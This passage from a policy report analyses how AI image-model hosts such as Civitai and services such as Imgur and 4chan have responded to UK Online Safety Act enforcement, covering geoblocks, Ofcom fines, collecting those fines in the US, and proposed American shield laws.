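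JanitorAI's block evidently took effect, because its FAQ later described it as in place. JanitorAI seems to have left because it ran out of time, whereas Civitai presented its block as a considered decision about cost. Both left just before the age-check deadline, and neither had left in March, when the risk assessments came due. This suggests that the age-check duty mattered more to them than the risk assessments.

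### Where British users get models now

Civitai has probably kept the block. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) collects the company's updates from mid-August to 20 November 2026, and none of them mentions a return to Britain. The updates include changes as small as a fix for an emoji bug in a chat box, so Civitai would probably have announced that it had restored British access. In 2025 the company said it would reconsider the block if the regulatory climate changed, but it expected British law to become stricter.

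British users have lost the site's image generator, its community and the chance to earn money there. They can still run the models they had already downloaded, which work on a home computer without connecting to Civitai. They can also reach the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country, or look for the same files on another host.

The best evidence of how easily models move between hosts comes from Civitai's ban on models of real people. After Civitai announced the ban, users organised on Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them there, about a tenth of the total, since Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. Its reporters worked from a list of deleted models provided by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

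The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", which hid what they were for, so a moderator who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. A separate website let users enter a model's original name, its old Civitai address or its hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file), and directed them to the copy. Someone had also written a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

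A British geoblock gives people much less reason to go to this trouble, because the files are still on Civitai and people can reach them with a VPN. For anyone who still wants a permanent copy, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers, and advertises that nobody can take them down.

British users who leave Civitai may also move to a host with looser rules. Civitai has banned models of real people since May 2025. Hugging Face's content policy prohibited non-consensual sexual content but, when 404 Media examined it, did not explicitly prohibit models that reproduce a person's likeness. The European non-profit AI Forensics later tested popular apps on Hugging Face and found lax safeguards against making intimate images, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating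 adult deepfakes*. The block therefore does little to hinder someone who wants to make fake nudes of a colleague, and hobbyists who used Civitai's generator for harmless images have probably lost more.

### British offences aimed at AI image tools

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates offences of making, possessing or supplying image generators designed to produce child abuse images or fake intimate images. These offences apply without any notice from Ofcom, which gives a foreign host a different problem from the one Civitai had in 2025. Ministers usually bring a statute of this size into force in stages, so a host needs to check when each offence starts.

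Much depends on what a tool was designed for. A model fine-tuned to undress people in photographs was plainly designed for abuse, while a general image generator that can be misused was not. Many of the files that Civitai deleted in May 2025 fall between the two. A LoRA that reproduces an actress's face can be used to make a film poster, or combined with a pornographic model to make abusive images. A prosecutor would need evidence of its purpose, such as the uploader's description or example pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* found the word "sexy" in the tags of 14.5 percent of the celebrity models, which suggests what some uploaders intended but would not prove much alone.

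The offences' reach abroad is less clear. British criminal law normally applies only to conduct within the country, but Parliament has often extended laws on sexual offences against children to cover British nationals and residents abroad. A British developer living in Berlin may therefore be more exposed to prosecution than an American in Ohio. A prosecutor could also argue that an American site supplies a tool in Britain whenever somebody there downloads it. Blocking British visitors would weaken that argument, but it would not help a host who later moved to Britain with the files on a laptop.

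The British police can most easily prosecute British users who possess such a tool and British uploaders who make one. To try a foreign host, prosecutors would usually have to wait for the host to visit or obtain extradition, which normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. This gives a foreign host some protection in practice, but a one-person host has more to fear from possible arrest when visiting Britain than from a fine that nobody can collect.

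These offences are also more likely to lead hosts to change their rules worldwide than to block Britain. Hardly any legitimate host wants to keep a tool built for child abuse images, and removing it for everyone loses no revenue the host would want to keep. Civitai's current terms for civitai.com already prohibit sexual content involving minors in any style, according to Releasebot. A host with such a rule still has to find the offending files, and their names may reveal little, as the copies on Hugging Face show. A large company can pay people to run suspicious models and inspect the output. Small hosts mostly have to rely on users to report such models, or stop accepting uploads from strangers.

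## Whether a block ends the liability, and whether blocked services return

Civitai blocked British visitors to avoid the Online Safety Act's duties. Ofcom generally accepts this approach if the block works, but it has fined some providers for what they did before blocking. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, took the same view of the image-sharing site Imgur. Some larger services that blocked a country or state partly reopened after age checks became cheaper for them.

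### Ofcom's conditions for a geoblock

Ofcom first published *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) in April 2025, less than three weeks after the first duties took effect. It said providers could choose to block UK users instead of protecting them, but a service would fall outside the Act only if the block was effective. A provider that advertised ways around its own block might still count as targeting the UK.

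By October 2025 Ofcom had rewritten this passage and no longer said that an effective block takes a service out of scope. It now says that it prioritises cases where enforcement would make people in the UK safer, and that it considers any block when deciding which cases those are. It monitors whether the provider maintains the block consistently. The provider must not encourage UK users to get around the block, for example by linking to a VPN.

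In November Ofcom added that providers must actively maintain their blocks, according to MLex's *Platforms must actively maintain geoblocks to comply with law, UK regulator says* (2025). People in the UK had been able to reach a blocked service through a mirror, a copy of the site at another address. A model host that uses mirrors to spread the load of large downloads could accidentally break this requirement. The rule on evasion concerns what the service itself promotes, so a host probably isn't in breach if a user recommends a VPN in a comment, but it might be if a moderator does so in a pinned post.

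The change in wording matters because the Act could still apply to a blocked site. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) against the pornography site fapello.com explains that any individual in the UK counts as a UK user. Someone who connects through a VPN is still in the UK, so a popular site might still have a "significant number" of UK users after blocking UK access. The law firm Linklaters, however, writes in *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1* that several providers took themselves out of scope "entirely" by geoblocking. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far, because Ofcom has not announced a fine against anyone merely for VPN users getting past a sound block.

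### Providers that blocked the UK after hearing from Ofcom

In June 2025 Ofcom opened investigations into seven file-sharing services that it considered at risk of carrying child sexual abuse images. Four of them (Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace) then blocked the UK. Ofcom closed their cases in October without announcing fines, but kept the right to reopen them. Nippybox and Yolobit became unavailable in the UK and, as far as Ofcom knew, elsewhere. It closed those cases in February and April 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025). That left only the investigation into Im.ge open.

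Like a model repository, these services let strangers upload files for others to download. Two similar services, 1Fichier and Gofile, stayed in the UK and installed software that compares uploads with known abuse images. Ofcom took no further action against them either. A model repository could use the same software on its users' pictures, but the software would not recognise a model trained to produce new abuse images.

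Itai Tech is closer to an AI host. It ran a "nudification" site, which used AI to make people in photographs appear undressed. In May 2025 Ofcom began investigating its lack of age checks under the part of the Act that covers pornography published by the provider itself. That part applies even if users cannot see one another's uploads, so a site that only runs an image model can fall under it.

Itai Tech blocked UK addresses during the investigation, but in November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer questions on time. Ofcom said it took the block into account when setting the larger fine. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the company still has obligations under the Act and that Ofcom will keep monitoring the site. Itai Tech was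 registered in the UK and had applied to be struck off the register, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*, so its payment is weak evidence of whether a foreign host would pay.

Fapello.com's operator introduced age checks on 27 November 2025, then replaced them with a UK block on 13 January 2026. In July Ofcom fined the operator £600,000 for the four months before the age checks, and £30,000 for withholding information about its revenue and its other services. Ofcom counted the age checks and the block in the operator's favour, and its lack of cooperation against it. A later block does not undo what the site gained by ignoring the rule, and Ofcom wanted the fine to remove that gain, including visitors the site might have drawn from competitors that had paid for age checks.

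Ofcom has also persuaded sites to block the UK without opening a formal investigation. By August 2026, its team for small but risky services had contacted sites that mainly host material harmful to children. Seven blocked the UK and two added age checks, according to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026). *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny* (Howse, 2026) reports that another three received warning letters after failing to engage.

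The programme on intimate images that Ofcom opened on 9 September 2026 has had similarly mixed results. By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services at high risk of carrying intimate images shared without consent. Several were installing a system that detects known images, and several had blocked the UK, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Ofcom did not say exactly how many took each step or name the services, so outsiders cannot tell whether any host AI models. The programme focuses on pornography and messaging services, but Ofcom plans to contact more small, high-risk services.

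The table shows the penalties for five services or groups of services that blocked the UK, including two cases discussed below.

| Service | UK block | Penalty announced | Position after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four file-sharing services | By October 2025 | None | Cases closed, may reopen |
| Itai Tech | During 2025 | £55,000 | Paid, case closed, still monitored |
| Fapello.com | January 2026 | £630,000 | Further £200 a day if it kept withholding information |
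| Overseas suicide forum | July 2025, later strengthened | £950,000 | Unpaid in July 2026, still monitored |
| Imgur | September 2025 | £247,590, for data-protection breaches | Must fix the breaches before returning |

Ofcom hasn't explained why it fined Itai Tech and Fapello but not the file-sharing services. One likely reason is that it sees deterrence as particularly important for pornography sites, which have strongly resisted age checks. If so, the two fines are a better guide than the closed cases to how Ofcom would treat a site that hosts AI models and has a lot of sexual content.

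The fines also show the risk in Lobsters' plan to wait and block Britain only if Ofcom threatened it directly. A low-risk forum can probably do this safely, but an image-model site without age checks would already be in breach when Ofcom's letter arrived, and a block would come too late to prevent a fine for the period before it. Civitai avoided this risk under the age-check duty by leaving Britain just before the duty began.

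### The most Ofcom can require

A case against an overseas suicide forum tested how far the Act reaches once a block is in place. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000. Ofcom had found the provider's UK block ineffective and inconsistently applied, and was preparing to ask a court to order internet providers to cut off access to the forum. The forum's provider then improved the block.

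In July Ofcom (2026) announced that this was the most it could achieve under the Act. It had found no further change that would materially restrict UK access without also affecting users worldwide, which would go beyond the Act. A court can order internet providers to block a site only while the site's provider is still breaking the rules, so the unpaid fine was not enough to justify an order. Ofcom also considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the site's provider removed its block, but the Act does not allow one.

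A foreign model host with a working block should therefore be safe from a court-ordered block, since Ofcom could not obtain an order even in this case. The host would still owe any fine for the period before the block, though it would be hard to collect abroad, as 4chan's case also shows. This protection may not last, because Ofcom and the government are reviewing whether to strengthen these powers.

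### Imgur

Imgur's owner, MediaLab, is a Californian company with no office or staff in the UK. The ICO wrote to MediaLab in August 2024 because Imgur did not check its users' ages, and opened an investigation that December. The ICO's *Penalty Notice MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) describes in detail how the company came to leave the UK.

In May 2025 MediaLab told the ICO that it was considering age checks and weighing their cost. It was also preparing a data protection impact assessment, which identifies privacy risks and ways to reduce them, it said. On 18 August it said it had stopped looking into age checks for the UK "due to the associated costs and the timing of our exit". The ICO sent a notice of intent on 10 September proposing a fine of £393,000, and MediaLab blocked British users on 30 September.

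MediaLab had therefore decided to leave before it knew the size of the proposed fine. The ICO's *Statement* (2025), issued on the day of the block, called the exit a "commercial decision". This is accurate, but the ICO's investigation had given MediaLab a reason to consider the cost. In the same statement, the ICO warned that leaving the UK does not let a company avoid responsibility for earlier breaches.

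On 4 February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab £247,590 for using the data of children under 13 without parental consent or another lawful basis, and for failing to assess the risks to children. The ICO estimated that about 96,000 British children under 13 had used Imgur in 2023. MediaLab argued that the block should count as mitigation. The ICO replied that the block had stopped the unlawful processing but had not addressed any harm children might already have suffered.

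The ICO did take the block into account at the last step of its calculation, when it checked whether the fine was proportionate. It started from the legal maximum for each breach, multiplied it by 15 percent for seriousness and then by 7 percent to reflect the company's turnover:

- £17.5 million × 15% × 7% = £183,750 for the lack of a lawful basis
- £8.7 million × 15% × 7% = £91,350 for the missing assessment

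These add up to £275,100. The ICO then took off 10 percent (£27,510) in total because MediaLab had blocked the UK, accepted the findings and promised to fix the problems before returning. Most of the drop from the original £393,000 probably came from newer turnover figures, because using 10 percent instead of 7 in the formula gives exactly £393,000.

The block also didn't end MediaLab's duties under data-protection law, because the company still held British users' data. The ICO expected it to keep a privacy notice available in the UK, let former users exercise their rights over their data, and delete what it no longer needed. A model host with user accounts would be in the same position, but one that let people download files without registering and kept few records about those people would have much less to do.

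MediaLab may return to Britain if it first assesses the risks to children and either uses age checks to limit Imgur to adults or obtains verifiable parental consent for users under 13. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) warns of further action if MediaLab resumes handling British children's data without these measures. Returning would therefore bring much the same costs that MediaLab left to avoid.

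### Pornhub and Bluesky

Aylo, which owns Pornhub and other pornography sites, complied with the UK's age-check rules for six months. From 2 February 2026 it blocked new British users from its free video sites but still let people who had already verified their age log in, according to 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub*. Aylo had already paid to check those users, so it kept them and avoided the cost of checking more.

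In May Aylo readmitted British users of iPhones and iPads running the latest version of Apple's operating system. Apple had begun asking users in the UK to confirm on the device that they were adults, with a credit card or an identity document. Android and Windows users remained blocked. 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again* reports that this was Aylo's first return to a market it had restricted because of an age-verification law.

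Aylo had asked Apple, Google and Microsoft in November 2025 to support age checks on devices, so its withdrawal may have been partly an attempt to pressure them. There is no evidence that the withdrawal persuaded Apple. But Apple's change moved the work of checking ages from Aylo to Apple, and Aylo returned only for devices with that change.

Small hosts could benefit from this more than Aylo, because they would spread the cost of an age-check system over fewer users. An image-model site could admit visitors whose devices have confirmed their age and block the rest. But the site would remain responsible if the checks failed, because Ofcom expects providers to make sure age checks are highly effective even when another company carries them out. The site would still have to assess its risks and moderate uploads.

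Bluesky, an American social network, blocked Mississippi on 22 August 2025. The state's law required it to verify users' ages and obtain parental consent for minors, and the US Supreme Court had just allowed the law to take effect. Bluesky told visitors that "as a small team" it could not justify the expensive infrastructure while legal challenges were pending, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*. Dreamwidth, an online journal service, also announced a temporary block. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reports that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor only stopped people under 18 in Mississippi from opening accounts.

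Bluesky complied with the age-check rules in Britain's Online Safety Act but thought that Mississippi's age-check law would "fundamentally change how users access Bluesky" (Robertson, *Bluesky blocks Mississippi under new age verification law*). In September it announced age checks for South Dakota and Wyoming while keeping Mississippi blocked, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2025).

On 8 December Bluesky readmitted adults in Mississippi but kept minors out. It had changed its age-check system and was applying the same policy in Australia, according to Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025). Bluesky still objected to the law. It most likely returned because it also needed the system elsewhere, so adding Mississippi took little extra work. Excluding minors probably helped too, since Bluesky would no longer need their parents'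 consent.

As more places require age checks, a host that has built them for one place has less reason to block users in the next. This helps only hosts that can afford to build the checks or can use someone else's. A small host that blocks each new place as its law takes effect never acquires age checks, so returning to any of those places costs as much as before.

Both companies are also much larger than most model hosts. Aylo has executives who deal with governments and device makers, and Bluesky, though small for a social network, built age checks for several jurisdictions within months. Both had people whose job included reconsidering the block, whereas a volunteer who blocks Britain may never think about it again. Bluesky is also an American company, so it cannot expect to ignore a fine from Mississippi as easily as one from abroad. The two returns show that companies can reverse a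 block when complying gets cheaper, but they are poor evidence of how often small hosts will.

### What a block achieves and what it costs users

Ofcom counts a block as protection because it keeps most people in the UK away from the material. It is unclear how many people get past the block. According to Linklaters, VPN use in Britain rose sharply in July 2025, when the age-check rules took effect, and Ofcom says it has since fallen back to its earlier level. But many people already used VPNs for other reasons, and the national total doesn't show how many of them visit a particular blocked site. The July rise also included people avoiding age checks on sites that had stayed open, so it doesn't measure the effect of geoblocks alone.

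A block works best against people who come across a site by chance. Children who would have found violent videos through a search are less likely to see them. Someone who wants a particular image model has more reason to use a VPN, and needs it only until the download finishes.

Users can also move to another host. Two of the file-sharing services under investigation were redirecting their users to Pixeldrain, a similar service. Ofcom thought Pixeldrain had not done enough to keep out abuse images and contacted it. Pixeldrain then improved its risk assessment and began comparing uploads with known images. These changes probably protected people better than a block on Pixeldrain would have, because image matching removes known abuse images for users in every country. But Ofcom cannot insist on such measures if a provider prefers to leave, and it would have to repeat the work with each new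 host that attracted these users.

A block cuts lawful users off from the whole site. Imgur's block also affected people who had never visited it, because many other websites display pictures stored there. Imgur told British users in a notice that these pictures would no longer appear either, according to Muffett, in *Imgur blocks access to UK users after [ICO] proposed regulatory fine*, who quotes the notice from a BBC report. In June 2026 a member of a support forum for Ubuntu, a free operating system, posted a screenshot through Imgur because the forum's own upload had stalled. A British member could not see it, apparently because of the block, according to *Issues uploading images to Ubuntu Discourse* (2026).

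Blocking access to open models could cause the same kind of trouble on a larger scale. Many programs download their model from a repository the first time they run. If that repository blocks Britain, the program fails for British users, even if its developer is willing to serve them and does not know about the block.

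## 4chan: refusing to comply and relying on American courts

Imgur and several file-sharing services left Britain under pressure from a regulator. 4chan, an American message board, has stayed open to British visitors without complying with Ofcom's requirements or paying its fines. In the decision rule, this is the choice to ignore the regulation, which makes sense if the regulator can collect nothing.

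### The information notice and the fines

4chan is an imageboard, where people post pictures and comments without creating accounts. *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, an introduction to the dispute by the law firm Katten, describes 4chan's operator as a Delaware company. The operator says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States.

Ofcom relied on 4chan's own marketing to show that the Online Safety Act applied. 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7 percent of its users were British, the second-largest share after Americans. These figures appear in the law professor Eugene Volokh's extracts from the later American court ruling, published on the Reason website. They imply about 1.4 million British visitors a month, which is hard to dismiss as insignificant. Using those visitors to sell advertising also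 made it easier to argue that Britain was one of 4chan's target markets. A model host that publishes visitor statistics to attract sponsors would give Ofcom the same kind of evidence.

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan did not answer, and Ofcom opened an investigation in June. Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which it needs to calculate the maximum fine. When Ofcom issued a provisional notice in August, 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served its papers properly. Ofcom imposed the first fine on 13 October, for the two unanswered requests.

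After that fine, Ofcom widened the investigation to cover the age-check duty that took effect in July 2025. It issued another provisional notice on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and announced three more fines on 19 March. The amounts in the table come from Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Each daily penalty could run for at most 60 days.

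| Breach | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Most 4chan could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unanswered information requests | £20,000 | £100 | £26,000 |
| No age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 | £480,000 |
| No adequate risk assessment | £50,000 | £200 | £62,000 |
| Missing terms of service | £20,000 | £100 | £26,000 |
| Total | £540,000 | | £594,000 |

Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the daily penalties for the unanswered requests reached £6,000, the most Ofcom could add.

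To justify the largest fine in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), Ofcom cited a finding that 59 percent of children had come across pornography accidentally. Ofcom's enforcement director called age checks and risk assessments "cornerstones of our laws", according to Nation.Cymru's *4Chan fined £450,000 by Ofcom for not protecting children from pornography*.

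In July Ofcom asked again for the £520,000 in fines it had imposed in March. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

### The lawsuit against Ofcom

4chan and Lolcow LLC, which runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They wanted the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026.

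Contreras based his decision on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally bars lawsuits against foreign governments and their agencies in American courts. He held that Ofcom was enough a part of the British state to qualify. The companies invoked an exception for commercial activity, which covers a state that acts as a private business would. A private business cannot demand documents from a stranger and fine it for refusing, and Curcio reports that Contreras rejected the companies' argument because Ofcom's conduct was regulatory.

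The companies also argued that letting Ofcom threaten Americans while it remained immune would be perverse. Contreras answered that Congress could remove the immunity. He wrote that the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

Google got an American ruling against the Canadian delisting order within months, but its opponent, Equustek, was a private company, as were Yahoo's French opponents. A host in dispute with a foreign regulator must usually wait for the regulator to go to an American court. If the regulator never does, the host may never get a ruling that the fine is unenforceable.

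Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether Ofcom can enforce its fines in the United States. He noted that the companies could contest Ofcom's actions in Britain. Ofcom welcomed the dismissal and said it could continue to carry out its duties under British law.

### Collecting a British fine in the United States

Contreras commented that Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to help it collect the fines, since 4chan has nothing abroad. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes two passages in which Contreras explained why the court might refuse. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and in 1995 one refused to enforce a British judgment for that reason. They also do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments, so 4chan "may find a receptive audience" even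 if the fines do not violate the Constitution.

Contreras did not need either remark to dismiss the case, so neither binds other judges. According to Byrne, neither side had argued the point about penal judgments. The first remark also depends on 4chan being right about the First Amendment, and Contreras expressed no view on that.

Byrne writes that 4chan's constitutional arguments "are correct", but the largest fine, for failing to check users' ages, may be the hardest to attack on those grounds. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring many pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, so an American judge could find the British age-check duty less objectionable than Byrne expects. The duties to write a risk assessment and add terms of service may be easier to attack, because they compel a company to write something.

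The rule against enforcing penalties gives 4chan a stronger defence, because it does not depend on what the British law regulates. Ofcom could first get a British court judgment for the unpaid fines, but American courts generally look at what the original debt was for, and these fines are meant to punish and deter. The appeal judges in Yahoo's case took a similar view of the French penalty. A model host could use the same defence against a foreign fine for missing paperwork, even in a case unrelated to speech.

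*The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (Byrne, 2025) goes further and argues that the law of the server's location governs the website. That is too broad. British law applies to 4chan as far as British courts are concerned, and Contreras did not hold otherwise. The location of a host's money also matters more for collection than the location of its servers, so Byrne's principle would do little for a developer who rents a server in Virginia but keeps savings in London.

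Ofcom has confirmed that it holds legal advice on whether it can collect fines without American help from companies that have no British assets. It declined a freedom-of-information request to release the advice.

### How much Ofcom has collected

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on 20 October 2026. The political blog Guido Fawkes reported that companies had paid two of eleven fines and that, among the sites with unpaid fines, four had blocked the UK and three were still running unchanged. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the report.

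The number eleven refers to providers, not fines. Two weeks earlier, Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online-safety group, had told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount.

Those two were almost certainly Itai Tech, which paid £55,000, and First Time Videos, which Ofcom had fined £80,000. The two amounts add up to exactly £135,000.

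If the four sites that blocked the UK and the three that carried on unchanged all belong to the nine providers that had not paid, two of the nine are unaccounted for. One may be the pornography provider that introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September. If it complied without paying, it would belong to neither group. The other may have taken its site down. The count is uncertain because Itai Tech both paid and blocked the UK. If it is one of the four, three non-payers are unaccounted for.

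In the passage Byrne quotes, Dawes said that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, "there will be a point" at which it would have to accept that it could not recover the money. She did not say that Ofcom had reached that point with 4chan, although Byrne and Guido Fawkes presented the evidence as an admission of defeat. But if 4chan's account of where it operates is accurate, Ofcom has little prospect of collecting from it.

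Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the same hearing that enforcement was about "genuinely changing behaviours" and not only fines, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). By that measure, Ofcom has done much better. If Guido Fawkes's count is right, only three of the eleven providers carried on as before.

The collection rate is also weak evidence of what large companies will do. Griffiths said Ofcom had begun with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expected larger firms to be more likely to pay. In a freedom-of-information reply in the summer, Ofcom said its fines on overseas providers came to £6.1 million, excluding daily penalties. A small American model host with no assets in Britain is much more like the providers that have not paid than like a large company.

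Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains how the regulator pursues unpaid fines. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If it has none, Ofcom often has to work with law enforcement agencies and private specialists abroad to find people and assets. It may then need a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some companies are harder to find because they have registered in places that publish little about their owners. A hobbyist who runs a model site under their own name is easy to find, but Ofcom would still need an American court's help to take money from their American bank account.

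### Orders against internet providers and payment companies

Ofcom can also ask a British court for orders against other companies, which it calls business disruption measures. These orders can require internet providers to block access to a service in the UK, and payment or advertising companies to stop dealing with it there. They do not require an American court's cooperation if the companies operate in Britain.

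The measures cannot shut down a website worldwide, and the suicide forum's case showed that they require a continuing breach. 4chan has kept serving British visitors, so it lacks the protection that a working geoblock gave the forum. If 4chan neither complies nor blocks British visitors, Ofcom could ask a court to block the site.

Byrne says 4chan would accept a block in Britain and has "already priced that in." He considers it Britain's sovereign right to restrict its own internet providers, but distinguishes this from requiring an American company to help. A block would lose 4chan some of the visitors advertisers pay to reach, although people using VPNs could still visit the site.

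A model host that charges for image generation might have more to fear from an order against its payment company. The order would apply only in the UK, but the payment company could drop the host everywhere, and Civitai's case shows how much that can cost.

Griffiths suggested several ways for Parliament to strengthen these powers:

- allow orders against services that have stopped breaking the rules, for example by blocking the UK, but could easily resume
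- allow orders for an unpaid fine alone
- make it easier to get an interim order before an investigation ends
- make clear that an order can extend to mirror sites without another court hearing
- let Ofcom itself require a provider to take interim action in an urgent case

Byrne predicts that Ofcom will ask Parliament for interim measures, and says Parliament rejected them before. But courts can already make interim orders. Griffiths says the difficulty is that Ofcom must show a breach is likely, which takes about as much evidence as a full order. He proposes requiring only reasonable suspicion in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm. A low-risk repository would probably not meet that test, but a site carrying models made to digitally undress people might.

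The proposal on unpaid fines would remove a protection that hosts now get by blocking the UK after being fined. This would do little harm to such a host, since it has already given up its British visitors. A British court order would mainly stop the host from returning to the UK without paying the fine.

### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

American supporters of 4chan want Congress to change the law under which its suit failed. The Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion (GRANITE) Act is before both the House and the Senate. It would prohibit federal and state courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines, orders or demands based on censorship laws. It would also remove sovereign immunity in such cases, so an American host could sue Ofcom without waiting for Ofcom to sue first.

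*How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), a commentary by the think tank R Street Institute in support of the House bill, explains that a successful plaintiff would get only a declaration that the foreign demand is unenforceable. A version introduced in Wyoming would have allowed damages of $1 million per violation or 10 percent of the defendant's American revenue. R Street prefers the federal approach because large awards encourage people to sue for the money.

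The second bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove immunity, according to Byrne. It is probably the bill described in *Second Bill Proposed to Shield US Sites From 'Foreign Censorship'* (2026), a report in XBIZ, a pornography trade publication. XBIZ says the bill would stop American courts from helping to enforce foreign speech laws, potentially including age-verification laws. GRANITE was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed either bill.

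The main argument for a shield law is that foreign rules affect what Americans can read and publish when a platform applies one set of rules worldwide. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra says in *The GRANITE Act* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans of every political viewpoint and offer targeted relief. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) also presents the bill as intended to make foreign rules unenforceable. Supporters have a precedent in the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 2010 to restrict the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments in American courts.

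The bills might add little, because American courts already tend not to enforce foreign penalties. A host with no foreign assets would get more certainty but would still have to pay a lawyer to obtain the declaration. R Street itself doubts that private lawsuits are the ideal mechanism. Other countries could respond by removing American agencies' immunity, so a shield law might harm the United States.

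The bills would not protect anything a host keeps abroad. In the Swedish commentary *GRANITE ACT*, Alexandersson (2026) expects the bill to help small platforms but not large social networks with European subsidiaries, because European authorities can still pursue those subsidiaries in Europe. The bill also would not stop a company from changing its rules worldwide to keep its European business. A small host with no European business is therefore among the most likely to benefit.

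It is less clear how well the bill would protect model hosts from AI laws. R Street describes a censorship law as one that restricts or penalises expression, targets speech for its content, viewpoint or speaker, or compels disclosures that would chill expression and conflict with the First Amendment if an American government required them. A duty to remove certain images would fit that description more easily than a duty to document how a developer trained a model. A court might first have to decide whether publishing model weights counts as expression.

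### What a small American host can infer

Suppose a developer in Ohio runs a model repository, keeps all their money in the United States and never expects to work or travel in Britain. 4chan's case supports ignoring the Online Safety Act rather than blocking British visitors. Ofcom would find it very hard to collect a fine. If a British court ordered internet providers to block the repository, the developer would lose roughly the same visitors as with a geoblock. The developer would not need to sue as 4chan did. 4chan lost its lawsuit, even though Byrne says its lawyers worked for free.

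Ignoring an information notice is still risky for the developer. Ofcom first fined 4chan for not answering one, before it had made a final decision about anything on the site. Failing to answer is also a criminal offence under the Act. A truthful reply might satisfy Ofcom if the repository is low-risk, but it could also give Ofcom the user figures it needs to show that the Act applies.

Open refusal seems to be rare. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. He has an interest in presenting his clients as exceptional, and he might not hear of a host that ignored its order without saying so. His figure also does not mean that the rest complied, since some may have blocked British users or shown that the Act did not apply to them.

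Travel to Britain adds the most risk for someone who runs a site without a company. That person owes the fine personally, and Ofcom could more easily serve court papers on them during a visit. They would not ordinarily go to prison for owing a civil fine, but they could face prosecution for ignoring an information notice. An employee of a limited company is at less risk from the company's debt, unless Ofcom has grounds to pursue them personally.

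If a host employs British staff through a British company, bailiffs may be able to seize that company's bank account or equipment. British staff, even unpaid moderators, may leave because they don't want to help run a service that openly defies a British regulator. A host that takes payments from British customers also has to consider how its payment company would respond to contact from a court or Ofcom.

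Unpaid British fines can matter even to a host with no connection to Britain today. Investors and buyers will usually ask about them, and a buyer with British assets may insist that the host settle them before a sale. Refusing to comply, as 4chan did, could then cost the host more than a geoblock would have. A developer who hopes to turn a free model site into a business therefore has a good reason to block Britain early, even if Ofcom could never collect the fine in Ohio.

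## Hugging Face, its uploaders and the EU AI Act

A developer in Ohio who only uploads their own model files to Hugging Face, and runs no forum or gallery, faces little risk under the Online Safety Act. The EU's AI Act affects them more directly because it regulates the people who release models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers who break them since 2 August 2026. Most hobbyists who fine-tune a model and upload it probably have no obligations under these rules, but working that out takes several steps.

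### Whom the Act covers outside the EU

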